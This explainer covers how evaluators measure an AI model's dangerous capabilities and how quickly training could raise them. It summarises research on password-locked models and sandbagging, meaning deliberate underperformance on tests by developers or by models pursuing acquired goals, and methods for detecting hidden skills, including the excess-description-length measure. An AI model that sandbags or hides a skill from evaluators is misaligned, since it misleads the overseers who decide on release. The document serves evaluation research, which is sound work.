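# Measuring what an AI model can do now and how quickly it could learn to do more

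## What a model can do now and what it could soon be trained to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm or could cause it on its own. The companies that build models run these tests, often before release, as do government bodies and independent research groups. Common subjects are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The result is usually a score, such as the share of hacking exercises the model completed. The score shows how the model performed when tested, but not how much more training it would need to score higher, which can differ greatly between models with the same score.

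*Capability* is how well a model performs a task under a stated amount of effort to get the best out of it. *Learnability* is how readily someone can bring the model to a level of performance it has not yet reached on a task. We measure learnability by the least training, using a stated method, that anyone has found to bring the model to that level.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says evaluators ask what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. On this account, an impressive skill is dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a plausible path to harm. Evaluators therefore have to decide who the actor is, what that actor already has, and what the *threshold* is, meaning the level of performance at which they judge that the task matters for risk. The choice of threshold can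 affect what they conclude. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

Scores also depend on test conditions such as the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about capability omits how the testers drew out the skill, it applies only to one testing configuration. The paper cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,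 which found that on certain multi-step tasks, changing the setup affected results far more than changing the model version.

Training a model is a bigger intervention than improving its prompt. A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and they strongly influence its output. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In the simplest version, the trainer supplies worked examples and adjusts the weights until the right answers become more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more common, so the trainer doesn't need to supply worked answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a commercial version in which the customer defines the grader. With *in-context learning*, the user puts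 examples or past attempts into the model's input, which improves its performance while that text stays there but doesn't change the weights.

### The learning curve

A *learning curve* plots one model's test score on one task against the amount of training it has had with one method. To draw the curve, researchers can train the model on 10 examples and test it, then do the same with 100, 1,000 and so on. The amount of training allowed before a test is the *budget*, which they can count in examples, training steps, compute, money or, with more theory, bits.

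Both quantities come off this one curve. Write s(n) for the score after training on n examples. A capability score is the height of the curve at one budget, s(n) for some chosen n, and the ordinary test of a finished model is s(0). The learning cost for a threshold T is the smallest n at which s(n) reaches T. (The AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, is a relative of this second reading.)

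Here is an invented example. Suppose that evaluators have set the threshold at 60%, and that they test two models at three budgets.

| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 62% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 63% |

Model A needs at most 100 examples to learn the task, while model B needs more than 100 but at most 10,000.

If a developer reports only today's score, which is 12% for both models and far below the threshold, a reader would conclude that they are equally safe. The report would not show that training on a hundred examples puts A over the threshold. Testing only after 10,000 examples makes the models look about equally dangerous, because they score 70% and 63%, both over the threshold. But someone who can gather only a hundred usable examples gets a working tool from A and almost nothing from B. Even the middle row, which separates the models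 most sharply, doesn't show whether B needs 200 examples or 9,000 to cross the threshold. To find out, the evaluators would have to train at budgets in between.

With real data, the encoding that works best when there are few training examples can work worst when there are many. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, studied which way of encoding data makes a task easiest to learn, a smaller problem than large language models. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from three encodings and plotted error against the number of labelled examples. With 60 examples, an encoding from a model that had itself trained on digits had the lowest error, at 0.70, against 0.88 for features from a network trained on photographs and 1.54 for raw pixels. With 31,936 examples, the digit encoding had the highest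 error, at 0.13, against 0.05 for the photograph features and 0.10 for raw pixels.

Whitney and colleagues then used the same curves to find how many examples each representation needed to reach an error threshold of 0.1. The borrowed features needed 3,395 examples and the raw pixels 31,936. The digit encoding never reached the threshold, so its entry was "more than 31,936". Their second experiment, on labelling parts of speech, is closer to the bottom row of the invented table. Two layers of an early language model ended with nearly the same error, 0.08 and 0.09, but one layer reached the threshold with 237,967 examples and the other needed twice as many.

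A curve can also flatten out below the threshold. Whitney and colleagues construct a case in which the encoding contains the right answer, flipped at random a fixed share of the time. Accuracy is good from the start, but more data doesn't improve it. If the threshold is higher than that accuracy, no finite amount of data is enough to reach it by that method.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

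If fine-tuning on a hundred examples raises model A's score by fifty points and model B's by two, A may already have had the skill. *Elicitation* brings out a skill that a model already has, and *teaching* gives it a skill or knowledge that it lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) treat which of the two occurred as the basic question to ask about any improvement from fine-tuning.

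A correct response to the question "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", but it could also be "a simple addition problem". A model that can add but responds in the second way would score zero on an arithmetic test. One example of the expected answer may be enough to fix that, because the example only has to show the model which of its existing abilities to use. A model that can't do arithmetic at all would also score zero, but one example would help it very little. Teaching a model a new skill tends to take more data, particularly when the skill has many separate parts, because the model can't perform reliably until the training data has covered them.

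A model may score zero on a test because it lacks the skill, or because it has the skill but answers in the wrong format, refuses, or misunderstands the question. A score at the level of guessing, such as about 12% on a test with eight options per question, is ambiguous in the same way. Testers can't distinguish these cases using the untrained model's score alone, but they often can after training it a little.

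Whether a skill is hidden or must be taught matters for risk because it affects who could train a model to use it. Donoway and colleagues argue that bringing out a hidden skill may take so little data and compute that people with few resources could do it, whereas having to teach a skill is a higher and more predictable barrier. The argument is plausible, but in this paper they support it only with theory and with simplified models that they offer as illustrations rather than as descriptions of how real networks learn.

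A steep curve is evidence of elicitation but not proof, because an easy task may take only a hundred examples to teach from nothing. Some early gains also have little to do with the skill. If a grader accepts answers only in a particular format, the first examples mostly teach the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone, so that nobody mistakes learning the format for learning the task. Model A needs a hundred examples to cross the threshold either way, so the reason for the steep curve matters less for predicting how soon the model could cross it than for guessing what else the model might be able to do after equally little training.

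### Method, data and budget

Saying that a model can learn a task is close to meaningless on its own, because with enough effort people can train almost any model to do some narrow task. They can even train it on the test questions, in which case it may score 100% from memory and then fail on a new question. A claim about learnability needs a stated training method, dataset and budget, and test questions held out of training.

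The method comes first because the curve depends on it as much as on the model. Whitney et al. and Donoway et al. both include the training algorithm in their definitions and warn that a different algorithm can give a different result on the same data. Success in an experiment therefore supports a firmer conclusion than failure. If evaluators reach the threshold with 100 examples, they have shown that 100 is enough, though a better method might need only 20. If they fail with 10,000, they have shown only that their own method failed with that many.

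The number of training examples doesn't measure how difficult or expensive they are to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. So few were enough partly because the stronger model produced good examples. Someone who had no access to a stronger model and had to pay experts to write 1,000 examples would face a different cost.

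Cost estimates have a similar problem because they depend on which stage of training they start from. The same review cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese developer. This leaves out *pre-training*, the long first stage that gives a model its general knowledge and uses most of the computing power. The $10,000 figure may be the right one for someone who can download the finished weights, but it is nearly irrelevant for someone starting with nothing.

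Companies sometimes fine-tune a model as part of testing it, and their documents can use *elicitation* broadly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that includes fine-tuning "to improve performance on the capability being evaluated", which could just as easily mean teaching the model something new as drawing out what it can already do. The reviewers remark that the company could have specified how much compute it used. Without that figure, a reader knows how well the model performed after fine-tuning but not how much compute it took to reach that level.

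### Who might do the training

The budget worth testing depends on who would be spending it. There are four main candidates.

People who have a model's weights are the least constrained in training it further. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that the developer can't recall them afterwards. People can then modify their copies on their own machines, where the developer can't see them do it, and remove the safeguards. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. Outsiders can also do extensive further training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter *The Batch*, the coding-software company Cursor took the open weights of Kimi 2.5, continued its pre-training on a large collection of code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't need to own the hardware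 either. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces a service that lets customers train open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without running any infrastructure.

A customer with fine-tuning access is in a weaker position, because the developer keeps the weights and can refuse a job or close the service. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products it is retiring. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Fewer customers can therefore fine-tune OpenAI's closed models, which makes the first candidate relatively more important.

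A model's developer has the weights, the training data and far more compute than most outsiders, and often keeps training the model after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *continual fine-tuning*, in which developers update a model in successive rounds and its capabilities accumulate. A score from before release applies only to the version tested.

The last candidate is a deployed system that keeps learning from its own use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. The company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. Cursor reports that the rate at which Composer's edits survived in users' code rose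 by 2.28%, a modest gain. The pre-release checks that Jackson and colleagues describe are meant to catch a version that has become worse, so detecting one that has become better at something hazardous would require a different test, run about as often as the weights change.

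## Models trained to hide a skill until a password is given

Elicitation methods are hard to check on ordinary models because nobody knows how much hidden skill the models have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the performance without the password.

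Part of the motive for training these models was concern about *sandbagging*, deliberately underperforming in a test. A developer could train a model to do badly in front of auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A model that had picked up unwanted goals in training might also underperform when it recognised a test. In both cases the ordinary test score would be too low, and a decision to release the model could be based on it.

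### How the lock works

The experimenters collect answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then fine-tune the strong model on both sets together, using the weak model's answer when a problem appears alone or with a wrong password, and the strong model's answer when the right password appears before and after the problem. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

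The finished model has two known scores. Without the password it performs about as badly as the weak model, and with the password it performs well, which proves that the skill is still there. Experimenters can therefore work out how much of the hidden performance a method restores. If P is the score with the password, and s(n) is again the score after training on n examples, then

share recovered = (s(n) − s(0)) / (P − s(0)).

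A method that does nothing recovers 0%, and one that fully undoes the lock recovers 100%.

### How many demonstrations restored the skill

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four realistic tasks and fine-tuned them on good worked answers, mostly from GPT-4 or from the datasets themselves.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Close to the password score; 4 worked nearly as well as 512 |
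| Mathematics (12,500 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Close to the password score; 4 worked nearly as well as 512 |
| Explaining errors in code (3,726 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Levelled off early, well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (15,439) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Close to the password score after a few hundred |

On tasks with long answers, training on one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks needed far more demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains less information than a page of working and is easier to memorise. Training worked best when it repeated the same few examples many times, so counting examples makes learning look quicker than counting training steps does.

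The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. On the error-explaining task, training on the reference answers never brought the model up to its password score, but training on the strong model's answers brought it very close. Demonstrations from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below the password score, no matter how many demonstrations the experimenters used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that these results weaken a conclusion Anthropic drew about the model.

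Recovery also spread beyond the problems in the demonstrations. After training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, the model recovered on the other branches or levels too. When the experimenters locked one model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either task raised performance on both. On multiple-choice questions, the amount of spread varied by subject. Recovery still spread somewhat when each subject had its own password, although those locks hid the skills less well even before the demonstrations.

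For cases where a tester can recognise a good answer but can't supply one, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, mostly a simple form called expert iteration. The locked model attempts 640 problems, a grader picks the best 64 attempts, the experimenters fine-tune the model on those, and the cycle repeats. After up to 50 rounds, or 32,000 graded attempts, the models had recovered most of their performance on code and error explanations. They did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so produced few correct solutions to reward. When the experimenters instead locked a model to produce random text, there were almost no good answers to reward. A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often helped a great deal.

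### The Elicitation Game

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They made the password lock more robust by adding *circuit breaking*, which trains the model's internal activity, and not just its output, to differ when the password is absent. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills, but *steering*, which adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity as it runs, could not. On code, only fine-tuning worked.

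Hofstätter's group released its models, and others have since tested them. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on two Mistral models, a base version and one trained to follow instructions. They also tried their own method, which learns small changes at selected *attention heads*, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The table gives the accuracy they measured, in per cent.

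| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
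| Learned changes at selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the plain password locks, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning. One model scored 51% with prompting but only 18% after fine-tuning of all its weights, so a tester who relied on that fine-tuning would have underestimated the model.

Le and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they fine-tuned eleven password-locked models of their own, recovering between 90% and 103% of the gap. The two groups used different models and training set-ups, and Niyigaba's fine-tuning results on one model varied by 17 points across five runs, so neither result establishes how well fine-tuning works in general.

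The ranking of methods also differed between ordinary models that Niyigaba and colleagues had only instructed to answer badly. On one general-knowledge test, fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 68%, while putting five examples in the prompt lowered it to 16%. Qwen3-32B scored higher with examples in the prompt (73%) than with fine-tuning (64%). Testers who try only one method therefore risk overestimating how hard it is for a model to learn a skill.

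Le and colleagues also retested steering. They compared a model's internal activity with and without the password, found the direction in which it differed, and set the activity to its with-password value along that direction. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on their eleven models, and 94% and 99% on Hofstätter's two password-locked Mistral models. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed flat until they had moved the internal value about 60% of the way, then jumped, which would explain why smaller nudges had failed. However, the method needs a sample of the model behaving honestly, which they obtained here by using the password. A version without the password recovered only about 28%.

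Almost nothing they tried worked well against circuit breaking. On their rebuilt version, every method, including fine-tuning, recovered 19% or less. On Hofstätter's released version, their steering method seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the choice of answer letter, but much of the model's text was incoherent. When they required coherent text, recovery fell to 35%.

### What a quick improvement proves

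When a password-locked model improves quickly, inferring that it already had the skill is correct, but the experimenters knew that beforehand. To find out how far to trust the same inference about other models, they also need to know how often models that lacked the skill improve quickly.

The nearest test is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some with a hidden skill, and another team tried to identify which ones. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But models with nothing hidden sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the testers wrongly continued to suspect it. An ordinary Llama model used for comparison gained 10 points on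 a reasoning test.

The size of the gain could also be misleading. One demonstration raised a locked model's score on a set of hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. At least 20 points of the improvement therefore came from something other than undoing the lock. The demonstration may have taught the model something, or brought out a skill that the password didn't. The testers also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which tends to inflate gains for every model.

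Improvement that spreads to other tasks is not a reliable sign either. Training the ordinary Llama model on one coding example raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training on the reasoning test itself did.

The inference needs a control, a model known to lack the skill. Ideally it would match the suspected model in size, design and general training, and differ only in never having learned the task. The experimenters would train both models in the same way on the same examples and compare the gains. If both improved by 30 points, the examples would be enough to teach the task, or at least the answer format. If only the suspected model improved, the training must have drawn on something that model already had, though that could be only parts of the skill.

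The models in Taylor and colleagues' study that weren't trained to hide a skill don't quite meet this standard, because they may still have had skills that ordinary prompts failed to bring out. They can show whether a quick gain is a sign of deliberate hiding, but not whether it is a sign of prior skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues nearly ran the right control by accident. To make Pythia-1B attempt the tasks at all, they had fine-tuned it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems. In mathematics, Pythia-1B was still very bad after training on about 1,250 worked solutions, while the locked Deepseek model started at a similar level and recovered after a handful of solutions. The contrast supports the inference, but Pythia-1B is also about seven times smaller and would probably learn anything more slowly. Their smallest experiment would allow a cleaner comparison. It used tiny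 models that applied a series of simple functions to four numbers, and the weak version left out half the functions. A model trained from the start on only the weak version would certainly lack the omitted functions.

The control is harder to build for large models because few people know everything in their training data. The obvious candidates are models whose developers filtered a subject out of that data. Facts that return after an attempt to delete them raise the same difficulty. Donoway and colleagues approach the distinction using excess description length, a quantity related to how much generalisable information a model absorbs from its training data.

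Researchers can also keep the same model and change the examples they train it on. Greenblatt and colleagues found that locked models improved slightly in two of four tasks even when trained on the weak model's poor answers. The locked models could learn little skill from those answers, so most of the gain presumably came from skill they already had. Greenblatt and colleagues treated this effect as a nuisance.

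With ordinary models, a rougher check is to sample many answers before any training. If one is right, later training may only be making a rare success common. According to *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), a growing number of researchers think that reinforcement learning usually does no more than this. The paper reports a training method that raised the share of competition mathematics problems a model solved in at least one of many attempts. It describes this as both an expansion of capability and the elicitation of a latent one, so the two can be hard to separate even given the results.

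A failure to improve after fine-tuning is just as ambiguous. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model performed almost as well as the original when given the password, yet fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the gap. Someone without the password would have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

### Whether ordinary models hide skills in the same way

A skill can become harder to elicit even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked a skill during the fine-tuning of models that process images and text. Some models never acquired the skill, while others acquired it and then got worse at it as training continued. In one case, blending the weights from before and after fine-tuning partly restored it.

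Greenblatt and colleagues expect such cases to be harder to undo than their own. They had trained their strong models to excel at the task before hiding the skill, which probably made it easier to recover. An ordinary model may not have had that training. They also suspected that a lock might be easier to remove if it was added by fine-tuning, and tested this with the tiny models. Models locked from the beginning of training still needed little data to unlock, though two to four times as much as those locked afterwards.

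Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of an instruction, a fine-tuned password lock or reinforcement learning, and found that each kind of hiding used a different internal direction. A correction developed on models instructed to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden performance in password-locked models. They have not tested underperformance that arose naturally.

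Reinforcement learning looks less dependable for restoring hidden skills now than it did in 2024. Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) trained reasoning models to underperform deliberately. Reinforcement learning failed to restore their skills, though fine-tuning on example solutions did so quickly. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training. The one-demonstration result is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate how many demonstrations an ordinary model with a hidden skill would need, so a tester who sees no change after four demonstrations has little reason to rule out such a skill.

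## Counting the information a model absorbs when it is trained

The number of demonstrations a model needs is a crude measure of how much it has to learn, because some demonstrations contain far more information than others, and the hundredth example of a pattern usually adds less than the first. In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues published a measure called *excess description length* (EDL), which estimates how many bits of information a model absorbed from its training examples that also help it on new ones. They expect eliciting a skill to take few bits and teaching one to take many, so EDL might help a tester tell whether a round of fine-tuning elicited a skill or taught it.

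### From loss to bits

A language model gives every possible answer to a question a probability. The *loss* on an example is low if the right answer got a high probability, and high if it got a low one. In bits,

loss = −log2(probability of the right answer),

so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/16 gives 4.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the most economical code uses about −log2(p) bits for a message of probability p. If two people have copies of the same model, the loss is therefore the number of bits one of them must send to tell the other the right answer.

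Donoway and colleagues build their measure on an imagined exchange between two such people, Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of the model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice has the training questions and their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities and sends it, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that example before going on to the next, so the copies stay identical. As the model improves, each answer takes fewer bits to send. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

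Alice's total is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example. Some of those bits have nothing to do with learning, because even the trained model can't predict every answer with certainty. To remove them, subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = (sum of the n losses before training) − n × (final model's average loss on test questions).

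Only the first pass through the data counts towards the sum. Training often repeats the same examples, but Bob already has the answers after the first pass, so Alice sends nothing more. If the later passes lower the test loss, they raise the EDL, because the model has extracted more information from the same data.

### A worked example

Suppose two models, A and B, start with a loss of 2.0 bits on the same task and end training with a test loss of 0.1. Model A trains on four examples, with losses of 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Model B trains on forty, and its loss falls by the same amount with each example, from 2.0 on the first to 0.1475 on the last.

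EDL for A = 2.6 − (4 × 0.1) = 2.2 bits

EDL for B = 42.95 − (40 × 0.1) = 38.95, or about 39 bits

B used ten times as many examples as A but absorbed nearly eighteen times as many bits, as one would expect if A already had most of the skill and B had to learn it. Further examples would barely change either model's bit count. For A, a fifth example would add another 0.1 bits, which the formula would then subtract.

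A low EDL suggests that a skill is easy to bring out only if the model's performance also improved a great deal. Suppose B's trainer had stopped after four examples. The losses would add up to 7.715 bits and the test loss would be about 1.81, so the EDL would be 7.715 − 4 × 1.81 = 0.475 bits. That is less than A's figure, yet B would have learned almost nothing. The EDL is zero both for a model that can't learn the task at all and for one that could already do it perfectly. Models should therefore be compared at the same final performance.

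Whitney and colleagues had proposed an earlier measure, *surplus description length*, which subtracts the best loss the model could reach. It doesn't reward poor training in this way, but the best possible loss is usually unknown, and the measure assumes an effectively unlimited supply of data. Donoway and colleagues replaced the best possible loss with the loss the model actually reached, so anyone can calculate EDL from ordinary training records. The two measures agree when training reaches the best possible loss.

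To tell elicitation from teaching, Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. The table gives this for A and B, assuming that each model's test loss at any point equals its loss on the next example, and that both stay at 0.1 once they reach it.

| Examples used | A, bits per example | B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
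| 10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

A's figure falls from the start because the first example produced most of the improvement. B's rises while the model is still learning, then falls. On their account, the first pattern is typical of elicitation and the second of teaching.

### What the toy models imply

Donoway and colleagues work through several artificial tasks to show when these patterns appear and what else could produce them.

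In the simplest case, the answers are random, as when someone labels pictures A, B, C or D by rolling a four-sided die. The best any model can do with a new picture is to give each letter a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. After a hundred examples Alice has sent 200 bits, and the final model would also need 200 bits for a hundred new pictures, so the EDL is zero. A large network could memorise all hundred letters, but that wouldn't help it with the next picture. EDL therefore doesn't count memorisation or computing effort. Experimenters can also check their results by shuffling the answers among the questions, which should bring the EDL down to about zero. If it doesn't, the model is probably learning something other than the task, such as the answer format or which answers are most common.

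Another toy model shows how one example can be enough. A model can apply eight rules for answering questions but has no information about which one the user wants. On a certain question each rule gives a different answer, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. Once the model has been trained on that answer, only one rule fits, and its loss on every later question drops to zero. The EDL stays at 3 bits, but the model benefits on every new question. Elicitation might work this way if fine-tuning mostly selects among things the model can already do. It couldn't work this way if the right rule were missing from the eight.

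The amount of information an example provides also depends on the kind of answer it contains. Donoway and colleagues suggest in one passage that a yes-or-no answer can provide much more than one bit about which rule applies, and this can be true of a single unexpected answer. If only one of the eight rules gives "yes", then a "yes" provides 3 bits and identifies the rule. But averaged over the possible answers, a yes-or-no question can't provide more than one bit, so identifying one rule from eight takes at least three such questions on average. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that password-locked models often recovered after one long worked answer but needed far more multiple-choice demonstrations.

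For teaching, the relevant toy model is a task with many separate parts. Suppose there are K parts, each training example shows one of them at random, and the model masters a part the first time it sees it. Until then, each question on that part costs an extra Δ bits (delta, a fixed amount). After n examples, the share of parts that the model hasn't seen is about e^(−n/K). Alice has paid the extra Δ once for each part seen so far, which comes to KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)). Over n new questions the final model would still pay nΔe^(−n/K) extra for the parts it hasn't seen. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives

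EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With a hundred parts worth one bit each, total EDL is about 0.5 bits after 10 examples, 26 after 100 and 96 after 500, then levels off at 100. EDL per example peaks at around 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the parts. Seeing all hundred takes about 519 examples on average. A tester who stopped after ten examples would see almost no gain from training and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn the task.

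A falling curve of EDL per example is weaker evidence of elicitation than a rising curve is of teaching. Under the same formula, if the task has only one part, the model learns it from the first example and gains nothing from the rest. EDL per example then falls from the start, just as it does when one example brings out a hidden skill, even though the model has been taught something new. The curve's shape also depends on the smallest dataset the experimenters try. If they had begun with forty examples in the table above, B's figure would only have fallen.

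Answer format can also disguise teaching. Suppose B must also learn to begin every reply with a set phrase, which adds 3 bits on the first example and none afterwards. EDL per example would then be about 3.05 bits after one example and 0.56 after ten, before rising to 1.05 after forty. Someone who tested only the first ten would see a falling curve and might think that B had the skill all along. In the appendix to their paper, however, Donoway and colleagues work through a version in which the format takes several examples to learn, and EDL per example rises from the start. Besides scoring the answer alone, they suggest teaching the format first, for example by putting a few examples in the prompt.

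In the last toy model, a rule saves 1 bit on each of the rare questions it applies to, which make up 1% of the total. Learning the rule lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so it hardly affects the EDL. Similarly, if a dangerous procedure has one step that almost nobody gets right, a model could learn that step with little change in the overall EDL, so testers would have to measure the step separately.

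### How few parameters are enough

EDL estimates how much a model absorbed. Experimenters can also limit how much it can absorb by training only a few of its *parameters*, or weights. Donoway, Joren, Somani and colleagues (2025) chose the parameters at random in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* and measured how much of the score gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this training closed.

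Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Between these ranges, the results followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The relationship held for several task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. It also held when the models were given more computing power to answer.

In a model with eight billion parameters, 100 parameters are one in every 80 million. Stored at 16 bits each, they could hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold much new knowledge, so most of what the model seemed to gain must have been there already. The experimenters describe their figures as upper bounds, because fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

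These figures don't measure how much data the training took. Finding the right values for 100 parameters might still take thousands of examples. Part of the gap may also come from answer format, which a handful of parameters could fix without making the model any better at the subject.

### Testing the two patterns on real models

*Bits That Count*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured EDL in real language models. It reports that when a model already had a skill, a few bits from a single example could often restore much of its best performance. Teaching a new skill to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

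Donoway and colleagues give some details in a preview of a companion paper, which appears to be this one. The models were Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B, presumably trained on the simple children's stories of that name. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily if the model already had the skill, but rose at first if the model had to learn it. Shuffling the answers reduced EDL to nearly zero, as expected from the random-answer example.

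The most useful experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. The experimenters first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, and then trained it on the task they were studying. Training that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation, and the amount of information the model absorbed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is close to the control that most work on sandbagging lacks, because the experimenters knew which version had learned the skill and could compare the two. The result is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference between the curves. A tester who has only one model and doesn't know what was in its training data still has to use the shape of one curve to infer what the model had already learned.

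*LoRA*, a widely used fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which saves memory and usually works nearly as well. In the companion results, Donoway and colleagues also report that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeds a certain number of bits per trainable parameter, about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. With 10,000 trainable parameters, LoRA would start to do worse at 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and above 10,000 bits for teaching.

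Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Their estimate covers all the facts a model holds rather than what it absorbs in one round of fine-tuning, but it suggests that the teaching limit may be related to storage space. The elicitation limit is 20 to 200 times smaller than their estimate, so lack of space probably doesn't explain it. Donoway and colleagues say that no theory yet explains the limits or their exact values. Using the limits to diagnose an unfamiliar model is therefore risky.

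### Limiting the parameters to expose a hidden behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), including Donoway, later restricted parameters to study behaviour instead of skill. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, they asked whether an auditor could detect something a model does only in rare circumstances. They fine-tuned models on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating a random fraction of the trainable parameters, then compared the result with training all of them.

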